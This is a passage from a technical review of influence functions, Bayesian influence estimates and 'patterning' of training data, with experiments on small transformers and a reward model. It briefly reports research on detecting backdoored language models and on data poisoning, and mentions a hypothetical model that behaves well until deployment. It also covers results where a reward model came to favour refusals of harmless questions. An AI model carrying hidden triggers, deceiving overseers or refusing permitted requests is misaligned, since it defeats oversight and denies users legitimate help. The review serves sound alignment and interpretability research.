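A small example shows how the two formulas differ. Suppose a model with two weights predicts s = w₁ + w₂, and two training samples have targets 1 and −1. With half-squared-error loss, ℓ₁ = (s − 1)²/2 and ℓ₂ = (s + 1)²/2. The total loss is s² + 1, which is lowest wherever s = 0. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves s and the loss unchanged, so the Hessian, which has 2 in all four entries, has no inverse.

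At w* = (0, 0) with γ = 1, the damped Hessian has 3 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, and its inverse maps (1, 1) to (0.2, 0.2). The gradients of the two losses are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the damped classical influence of the first sample on the second's loss is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

Under the local posterior, s follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.4. Expanding the two losses gives Cov(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) = Var(s²)/4 − Var(s). For this distribution Var(s²) is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, so the covariance is 0.08 − 0.4 = −0.32 and the BIF is 0.32.

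The targets conflict, so up-weighting the first sample raises the loss on the second, which makes both values positive. The difference of 0.08 is a higher-order term. Extra weight on the first sample pulls the average of s towards 1, but it also narrows the spread of s, which slightly lowers the average loss on the second sample. The classical formula includes only the first effect. In general, when the posterior is close to a normal distribution, the damped classical influence is the leading term of the local BIF.

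The higher-order term can make the estimate less accurate. Retraining this model to its minimum with slightly more weight on the first sample would raise the loss on the second at a rate of 0.5. Damping reduces the classical estimate to 0.4, and the higher-order term moves the BIF further from 0.5, to 0.32.

### Estimating the BIF

The procedure needs only a trained model, the training examples of interest and some queries.

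1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Compute and record the loss on every chosen example and every query.
3. Take one SGLD step to reach new weights nearby.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually in several independent runs from w*.
5. For each pair of example and query, compute the covariance of the two lists of losses and reverse its sign.

With batch size m and step size η, step 3 changes the weights by −(η/2)[(nβ/m)Σ∇ℓₖ + γ(w − w*)], plus noise of variance η. The sum runs over the batch, and nβ has the same role as in susceptibilities. Researchers often convert the covariances to correlations, which lie between −1 and 1, so that examples with unusually variable losses don't dominate.

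### What the covariances pick up

A language model has a separate loss for every token, so the same samples can be used to measure each token's influence on every other without extra compute. In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found strong links between translations ("She" and "elle"), between numerals and their spellings ("3" and "three"), and between related words such as "objectives" and "goals".

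These are selected examples, and the results for whole texts were less impressive. When the team ranked 400 training texts by their influence on one chatbot answer, neither the BIF nor EK-FAC put obviously relevant texts at the top. Much of the BIF's ranking came from tokens that the texts and the answer shared, such as "to" and full stops.

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) used the same covariances, without the minus sign, to measure how similarly a network treats any two inputs. They trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97 and compared 10,000 inputs. Covariances between the two tasks were close to zero, and a map of the correlations separated addition from division, as their theory predicts for tasks that use independent mechanisms. But the tasks had separate input vocabularies, so each necessarily had some weights of its own, and the researchers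 had not established that the rest of the computation was separate.

They then mapped 10,000 photographs using Inception-v1, an image classifier. Animals and objects formed separate regions, with fruit and vegetables between them. Dogs, birds and insects formed smaller groups within the animal region. The layout broadly matched WordNet, a hierarchy of English words that also organises the photographs' labels. Broad divisions appeared earlier in training than fine ones.

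In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) adapted the sampling method to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. They flag an input if its loss correlates weakly with the losses on trusted examples, and this worked well in language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The result is good evidence that the covariances carry information about how a model processes an input, but it doesn't test whether they predict the effect of changing the training data, because the method never uses that data.

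### Predicting the results of retraining

The standard test of attribution is the linear datamodelling score. Researchers retrain a model once on each of many random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they predict the loss on every query by adding up the influences of the examples in the subset, then compare the predicted ranking of the queries with the actual ranking after retraining. The score is the average rank correlation over all the retrained models, where 1 means perfect rankings and 0 means no relationship.

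Kreer and colleagues trained ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a data set of small labelled photographs. They retrained the classifier 100 times, used 10,000 test images as queries and repeated the whole experiment five times. The BIF and EK-FAC scored about the same. EK-FAC was slightly ahead on larger sets of training images, though within the margin of error, and the BIF was slightly ahead on smaller ones. Both beat two simpler methods. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

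The higher-order term might explain the BIF's advantage on small sets, but the team could not rule out approximation errors in EK-FAC or some more mundane difference. The scores also varied widely with the random seed, although the BIF and EK-FAC agreed within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions don't fully capture what happens when examples are missing.

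Some of the noise comes from retraining, because random starting weights and data order affect the result. *MAGIC*, a different attribution method, holds both constant and differentiates through the whole training run. This gives the exact influence for that run, but *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the results depends on the training recipe.

*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that a method can achieve a high rank correlation and still make large errors in the predicted values. It could put the queries in the right order but badly misjudge how much a change in the data would matter, which a developer also needs to know.

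The BIF did worse on a language model. The team fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia passages, and used each method to predict the models' losses on 256 other passages. EK-FAC scored 0.221 and plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, scored 0.198. The BIF scored 0.110, its best result from a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampler and expect better samplers to close it. They may be right, but the older methods did better in the only retraining test on a language model so far.

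### Speed, and the size of the data set

For larger models the BIF's advantage is speed. Kreer and colleagues timed both methods on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 400 training texts and 18 queries. On the largest models the BIF was about 100 times faster, with similar peak GPU memory. Retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so the test measured time and memory but did not check whether the BIF's answers were right.

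The comparison also favours the BIF because it involves few examples and queries. EK-FAC spends most of its time fitting an approximation of the Hessian, which researchers only need to do once. The BIF skips this step but has to compute the loss on every example at every draw. With 2,000 draws, the 418 texts in the test required 836,000 loss evaluations, and a million training texts would require two billion.

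Hoogland presents the BIF's better scaling with model size as a good trade for its worse scaling with data-set size. The worse scaling is awkward for a programme about choosing training data, since modern training sets contain trillions of tokens. The team's conference slides list about 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters among the current limits. TrackStar, a classical method that stores compressed gradients, has covered 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, although such an index can take up to 87 terabytes. The BIF is better suited to studying a small set of suspect examples closely.

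### Whether classical influence needs a unique minimum

Kreer and colleagues call the classical formula ill-defined for neural networks. A commenter on Hoogland's announcement of the BIF disputed this, citing *Distributional Training Data Attribution* by Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025). In that paper's argument, an extra example shifts the weights slightly at one training step, and each later step multiplies the shift by I − λH, where I is the identity matrix, λ is the learning rate and H is the Hessian for that step's batch. Under certain assumptions, if training settles at a local minimum, the accumulated shift converges to the classical formula's result, with a pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse. The pseudo-inverse inverts the Hessian along curved directions and ignores the flat ones, so movement along flat directions remains undetermined.

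In the two-weight example, the pseudo-inverse gives 0.5, exactly the result of retraining, so the lack of a unique minimum is a weaker objection to classical influence functions than the paper suggests. Two arguments for the BIF still hold. Using a pseudo-inverse doesn't reduce the computation needed for a large network. The theorem also applies to training that continues until it settles, whereas researchers can calculate the BIF at any checkpoint. The commenter accepted that the theorem's assumptions are debatable, but found them more reasonable than assuming a global minimum.

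### How far to trust the sampler

The BIF avoids the error of approximating the Hessian but introduces sampling error. Two of its settings, nβ and γ, are also part of its definition, because they determine the distribution over which the covariance is taken. Across their experiments, Kreer and colleagues used nβ from 10 to 2,000 and γ from 300 to 50,000. The CIFAR-10 scores were stable over a wide range of settings as long as the sampler converged, but the Pythia-14M scores were not. The team suggests the settings act like the resolution of a microscope. When the query was a lemon, oranges were helpful according to the BIF but harmful according to EK-FAC. Both results could be right if training on oranges helps a model recognise fruit in general but makes it harder to tell one fruit from another. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying the settings systematically.

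There is also little theory on when SGLD works. Most convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with the size of the weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that this assumption fails even for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly.

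Hitchcock and Hoogland used the same deep linear networks to build a benchmark for samplers. Mathematicians can calculate the exact LLC of these networks, and a sampler that explores its surroundings faithfully should recover that value. They compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, did best overall and was accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its runs diverged.

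When the step size is too large, the RMSProp version produces absurd values or none at all, which a researcher will notice. But plain SGLD can produce a plausible wrong answer, as it did on attention heads in a four-layer transformer. Kreer and colleagues also recommend preconditioned versions. However, estimating the LLC requires only the average loss over the samples, so a sampler could pass this benchmark and still misestimate the covariances between individual losses that the BIF requires.

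### Influence changes during training

A single influence score also hides when an example mattered. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, a project that Hoogland conceived and led, argue that influence should change most when a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. Suppose the posterior has probability π in one region of weights and 1 − π in another. The covariance of two losses then includes the term

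π(1 − π) × (difference in average ℓᵢ) × (difference in average ℓⱼ),

where each difference is between the two regions. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the regions are equally probable and about 0.01 when one has 99% of the probability. Influence can therefore spike during a transition, and it can change sign if the examples interact differently in the two regions. This argument concerns the full posterior, while the measurements use a local one that may not reach both regions.

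Lee and colleagues tested the Bayesian influence function (BIF) on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of living things. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. The "dog" example at first lowered the loss on "sparrow", since both are animals, but raised it later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. When the team left an example out for only a short part of training, the effect was largest at the BIF's peak.

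In Pythia models, the influence between tokens in repeated sequences began to rise about 128 steps into training and peaked at about 30,000 steps. An earlier study had found that the induction circuit develops over a similar period. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early, but soon began to interfere as the model learned to tell them apart. A score from the end of training would miss the earlier relationship, and the two effects could cancel out in a total over the whole run.

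### From influential examples to useful changes

Finding influential examples helps alignment only if it helps developers decide what to change. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, a study from outside Timaeus, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then intervened on 2.5% of the data and retrained.

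Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses while keeping the questions had a much stronger effect, which was also stronger than that of rewriting randomly chosen examples. Rewriting also had a stronger effect than reweighting when they tried to change how often a 7-billion-parameter model refuses harmful requests. On one benchmark, the model's refusal score was 0.841. Up-weighting examples that should have encouraged refusal lowered it to 0.816, and rewriting those examples to discourage refusal lowered it to 0.416.

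Luo and colleagues also calculated the BIF. Like EK-FAC, it scored the rewritten responses as encouraging the target behaviour more than the originals did. They did not compare how well the two methods predict the results of retraining, and they chose the examples with EK-FAC, so the failure of reweighting is not direct evidence against the BIF. But both methods estimate the effect of a very small change in weight, and doubling the weight of 2.5% of the data is not a small change. In these experiments, influence scores were better for choosing which examples to intervene on than for predicting the effects of reweighting.

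## How patterning chooses data to build a wanted structure

Susceptibilities and influence functions estimate how a model responds to a change in its data. Patterning reverses this by starting from a wanted response and looking for data that would produce it. In the September 2025 talk, Hoogland described it as designing changes to the training distribution, over the course of learning, that give a model the exact properties its developers want. Hoogland compared this to condensed matter physics, where researchers can sometimes work out a recipe for a material with the optical or magnetic properties they want. This degree of control was a long-term hope. The only experiment Hoogland mentioned was an early one in which George Wang changed the training data to try to remove a feature from a model.

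Wang and Murfet expressed the idea as an equation in *Patterning* (January 2026) and tested it on small transformers. A second paper, in September, reported a test on a much larger model. Hoogland did not co-write either paper.

### Inverting the susceptibility matrix

Let μ be a list of averages over the local posterior, with one entry for each observable, such as one for each attention head. These averages stand in for the model's internal structure. Arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with a row for each observable and a column for each training example. If dq is a small change in how much weight the examples get, the structure changes by

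dμ = nβ χ dq.

Patterning fixes the wanted dμ and solves for dq. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many solutions exist. A standard tool called the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, written χ†, picks the smallest one, measured by the sum of squared changes:

dq = (1/nβ) χ† dμ.

If no change in the data hits the target exactly, the pseudoinverse gives one that comes as close as possible.

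In an invented example with nβ = 1, a researcher watches two heads and can vary the amounts of two kinds of text, while other data that affect neither head keep the total constant. One more unit of the first text raises the first head's average by 1 and the second head's by 0.9. One more unit of the second text raises the first head's average by 0.9 and the second head's by 1. To raise both averages by 0.19, the researcher adds 0.1 units of each text. To raise the first by 0.19 and lower the second by 0.19, the researcher must add 1.9 units of the first text and remove 1.9 of the second, because the effects of these two changes nearly cancel. The response is the same size, but the change in the data is 19 times larger. If both texts raised both averages by exactly 1, no mixture could raise one average and lower the other.

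The same holds for larger matrices. A singular value decomposition splits χ into pairs, each of which links a pattern in the data to a combination of observables with strength σ. The pseudoinverse divides by σ, so moving a weakly coupled combination takes a large change in the data, and combinations with σ = 0 don't respond to first order. In the small transformer, with both layers taken together, PC1 accounts for 95.75% of the variance and PC2, which picks out the induction circuit, for 2.24%. Since σ grows with the square root of the variance, a given movement along PC2 takes roughly 6.5 times as much change in the data as one along PC1, and the same movement along the fifth component takes about 20 times as much.

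Weak coupling also magnifies measurement error. If the researcher in the example measured both 0.9s as 0.95, the calculated change would double, from 1.9 to 3.8 units. Elliott and Murfet recommend ridge regularisation, which damps the weakly coupled directions rather than dividing by very small numbers. This makes the calculated change more stable, but its predicted effect no longer matches the target exactly.

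Reweighting is also limited to examples already in the data set, and the equation controls only the observables that someone has chosen to measure.

### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet's first experiment used the same small transformer. If the target is PC2's combination of heads, the equation returns PC2's data pattern, so they reweighted tokens by their PC2 scores. Repeated sequences have strongly negative scores. Wang and Murfet multiplied the training loss on tokens scoring below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4, kept tokens scoring above 0 at a weight of 1, and interpolated the weights for scores in between. They trained four models at each setting.

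Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at weight 0. At weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier and performed induction more strongly. Models trained at the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained at weight 4 often had three.

Setting the weight to 0 also somewhat changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and the normally weighted model had the lowest loss on the original data. The intervention followed the equation only loosely. The equation calls for opposite changes to repeated sequences and word endings, because PC2 contrasts the two, but Wang and Murfet left word endings at their normal weight.

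A simple program that looks for repeated pairs could probably have found most of the tokens that Wang and Murfet reweighted. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained with a rule of this kind. The rule removed the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that a model could predict by copying what followed an earlier matching pair.

Wang and Murfet did not compare their selection with such a rule, but they note that negative PC2 scores reliably coincide with a heuristic definition of induction patterns, which suggests that the two selections would overlap heavily. The rule would have required almost no computation, whereas measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much as training the model. The experiment is good evidence that susceptibilities identify the right data in a case where the answer is known, but patterning would be worth the computation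 only for structures that nobody can describe with a rule.

In two other experiments in the paper, Wang and Murfet changed the data by hand instead of using the equation. The model had arranged one group of tokens, the "spacing fin", by the number of preceding spaces. This fin lost its shape when they collapsed runs of spaces in the training text. When they replaced about half of all closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, a similar fin formed for brackets. These results support the claim that data shape a model's structure, and show how much researchers can achieve by inspection and guesswork.

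### Choosing between two algorithms

The second experiment is a harder test because the training loss can't distinguish the two outcomes. A small transformer classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as correctly or incorrectly formed, and it can learn either of two algorithms. Nested checks that every bracket closes after it opens, while Equal-Count only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both accept `(())` and reject `((()`. They disagree on `))((`, which has equal numbers in the wrong order, but the training set contains no strings of that kind, so either algorithm gets every training example right. On the omitted strings, a Nested model has an accuracy near 1 and an Equal-Count model near 0. Wang and Murfet took the task from Li and colleagues (2025), along with 30 already trained models.

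Both solutions have zero loss, so their free energies differ only in the λ log n term, where λ is the LLC, and the Bayesian posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC. To leading order, raising a solution's LLC by 1 divides its odds by n, which is 200,000 here. So the plan was to find data that would raise the LLC of the unwanted solution.

Each training string has a susceptibility at the Nested solution, χ_N, and another at the Equal-Count solution, χ_EQ, which measure how extra weight on the string would change each LLC. If the two rows of the matrix have about the same overall size, the pseudoinverse gives a simple rule for favouring Nested:

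change in a string's weight ∝ χ_EQ − χ_N.

A string with a large positive gap makes Equal-Count more complex relative to Nested. To favour Equal-Count, one reverses the sign.

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings. They averaged them over the three models that did best on the omitted strings and the three that did worst, and looked at the strings with the largest gaps. Two types stood out:

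- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. They had high susceptibilities at the Nested solution, so adding them should favour Equal-Count.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other and tend to run ahead on closing brackets, as in `)))(`. They had high susceptibilities at the Equal-Count solution, so adding them should favour Nested.

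Both algorithms reject both types, so the new examples don't reveal the answer on the omitted strings. Wang and Murfet wrote a program to generate more of each type, swapped them in for some of the other incorrect strings, and trained 100 new models on each data set.

| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
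| More "almost nested" strings | Rise at Nested | Rose at Nested, barely changed at Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Rise at Equal-Count | Fell at both, and further at Nested | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" data, all 100 models learned Equal-Count, as planned. Someone relying on intuition to teach nesting might have added near misses like `(())))` as difficult examples, which would have produced the opposite result.

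The "almost equal" data moved the models in the intended direction, but not in the way the theory had predicted. It was supposed to make Equal-Count more complex, but it made both solutions simpler, especially Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for the linear approximation. Only about 0.5% of randomly generated strings are "almost nested", but these made up more than a third of the incorrect examples in the modified set. The share of "almost equal" strings rose from about 4% to about 70%.

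Human judgement may also have contributed. The strings that most strongly favoured Nested were correctly formed, but Wang and Murfet could not see what they had in common, so they used incorrect strings with nearly as large a gap. They then generated new strings from their own description of the incorrect ones, and that description may have missed whatever made the originals influential.

Wang and Murfet could calculate the gap only because they had examples of both kinds of model, and they needed the omitted strings to tell those models apart. A developer who had such strings could add them to the training data instead. Patterning would be most valuable where no such test exists, as with a model that behaves well until deployment, but a developer would then also struggle to get known examples of the good and bad solutions.

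### When changes to the data are not small

The linear formula is exact only for infinitesimal changes and can fail badly for larger ones. In the earlier example with two equally probable settings of the weights, it was almost exactly right for 1% new data. With 20% new data, it predicts that the observable's average will fall from 2 to −1, while the exact answer is 1.005. An average of −1 is impossible because the observable is at least 1 at both settings.

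Developers who want a visible change in a model will usually need to change the data substantially, and weakly coupled targets need the largest changes. The formula also assumes that the effects of separate changes add up. Clarke and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They did not study patterning, but their result suggests that data changes of a practical size may interact in ways a linear formula would miss.

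### Patterning a larger model

The September 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues tested the method on reward models' tendency to prefer long and heavily formatted answers even when those answers are wrong. The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on 74,508 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. They calculated how extra weight on each pair would change the model's loss on three parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. Their first target was to raise the loss where the better answer has the richer style and lower it where the worse answer does. A second target set separate goals for five subject areas, for a total of 15 observables.

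| Training data | Better answer has richer style | Styles match | Worse answer has richer style | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three-observable target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-observable target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

These are average accuracies over five training runs. With the simpler target, the model gained 14.2 percentage points where style misled and lost 14.0 where style helped. It became less biased but no better at judging content, since its accuracy on answers with matching styles fell slightly. The team consulted RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, when choosing the targets, so neither benchmark was a held-out test.

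The simpler target also had a safety-relevant side effect. Some RM-Bench questions sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the correct choice is a helpful answer rather than a refusal. Where the helpful answer also had the richer style, accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The team suspected that the drop came from down-weighting 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27. When the team reset these weights to 1 and retrained, accuracy recovered to 83.0% and the gain on misleading styles remained. The fifteen-observable target avoided most of the drop in accuracy without this fix, but it reduced performance on RewardBench 2 more.

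The calculation gave negative weights to 5.3% of the pairs for the simpler target and 18.1% for the other. The team swapped the labels on these pairs, so that the model learned to prefer the answer originally marked as worse. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic and that their changes were far outside the linear range. They say the theory gives the direction of the change, and they treat its size as something to tune by experiment.

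This study did compare patterning with a simple rule, which reweighted pairs by the difference in length alone. In a single run, the rule raised accuracy to 72.0% where style was misleading but lowered it to 46.3% where style was helpful. It also lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning in the same run. But the team matched the rule's strength to patterning's weights instead of tuning it, so a gentler rule might have done much better.

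Ordinary data curation can achieve far more than patterning when developers can afford it. Wang and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores 93.5% where style is misleading. It was trained on 40 million pairs, more than 500 times as many as they used, so patterning may still be useful when new data are expensive. But SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model, has raised scores by up to 13.2 points without retraining.

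Wang and Murfet want to use patterning to control which mechanisms form inside a model, whereas curators usually select data to improve a benchmark score or lower the loss. The reward model experiment lost this distinction because it used benchmark losses as its observables. Wang and colleagues accept that their method can be read as data curation based on influence functions. Nobody has yet used patterning to build or remove a known internal structure in a large model.

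### What further scaling would require

Developers would first need to know which structures to aim for. Wang and Murfet suggest that an honest model might satisfy the constraint that "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". They have not identified such patterns or measured how any component responds to them. A model that met this constraint might also be unable to recognise deception by others.

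Measurement would also have to take less compute. The susceptibilities for the reward model took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, for a data set that is tiny by pretraining standards. Wang and Murfet expect measurement to take less compute relative to training as models grow, because training compute rises roughly with the square of model size, while the compute needed to measure one checkpoint rises in proportion to model size. They also propose training a second model to predict susceptibilities. Another option is to reuse weights calculated on one model to train others. Those from the 9-billion-parameter model improved accuracy on misleading styles by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

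Finally, developers would need to correct the data repeatedly during training. In all these experiments, the researchers measured finished models, calculated one set of changes and applied them from the start of a new run. But Lee and colleagues found that an example can help at one stage of training and hurt at another, so weights calculated at the end may be wrong for earlier stages. Taking a small step, measuring again and recalculating would address this problem and keep each change closer to the linear range. Wang and Murfet plan to develop this form of patterning. In the reward model study, the closest attempt so far, the researchers found a flaw in their first target, wrote a more detailed one by hand and trained again from the beginning.
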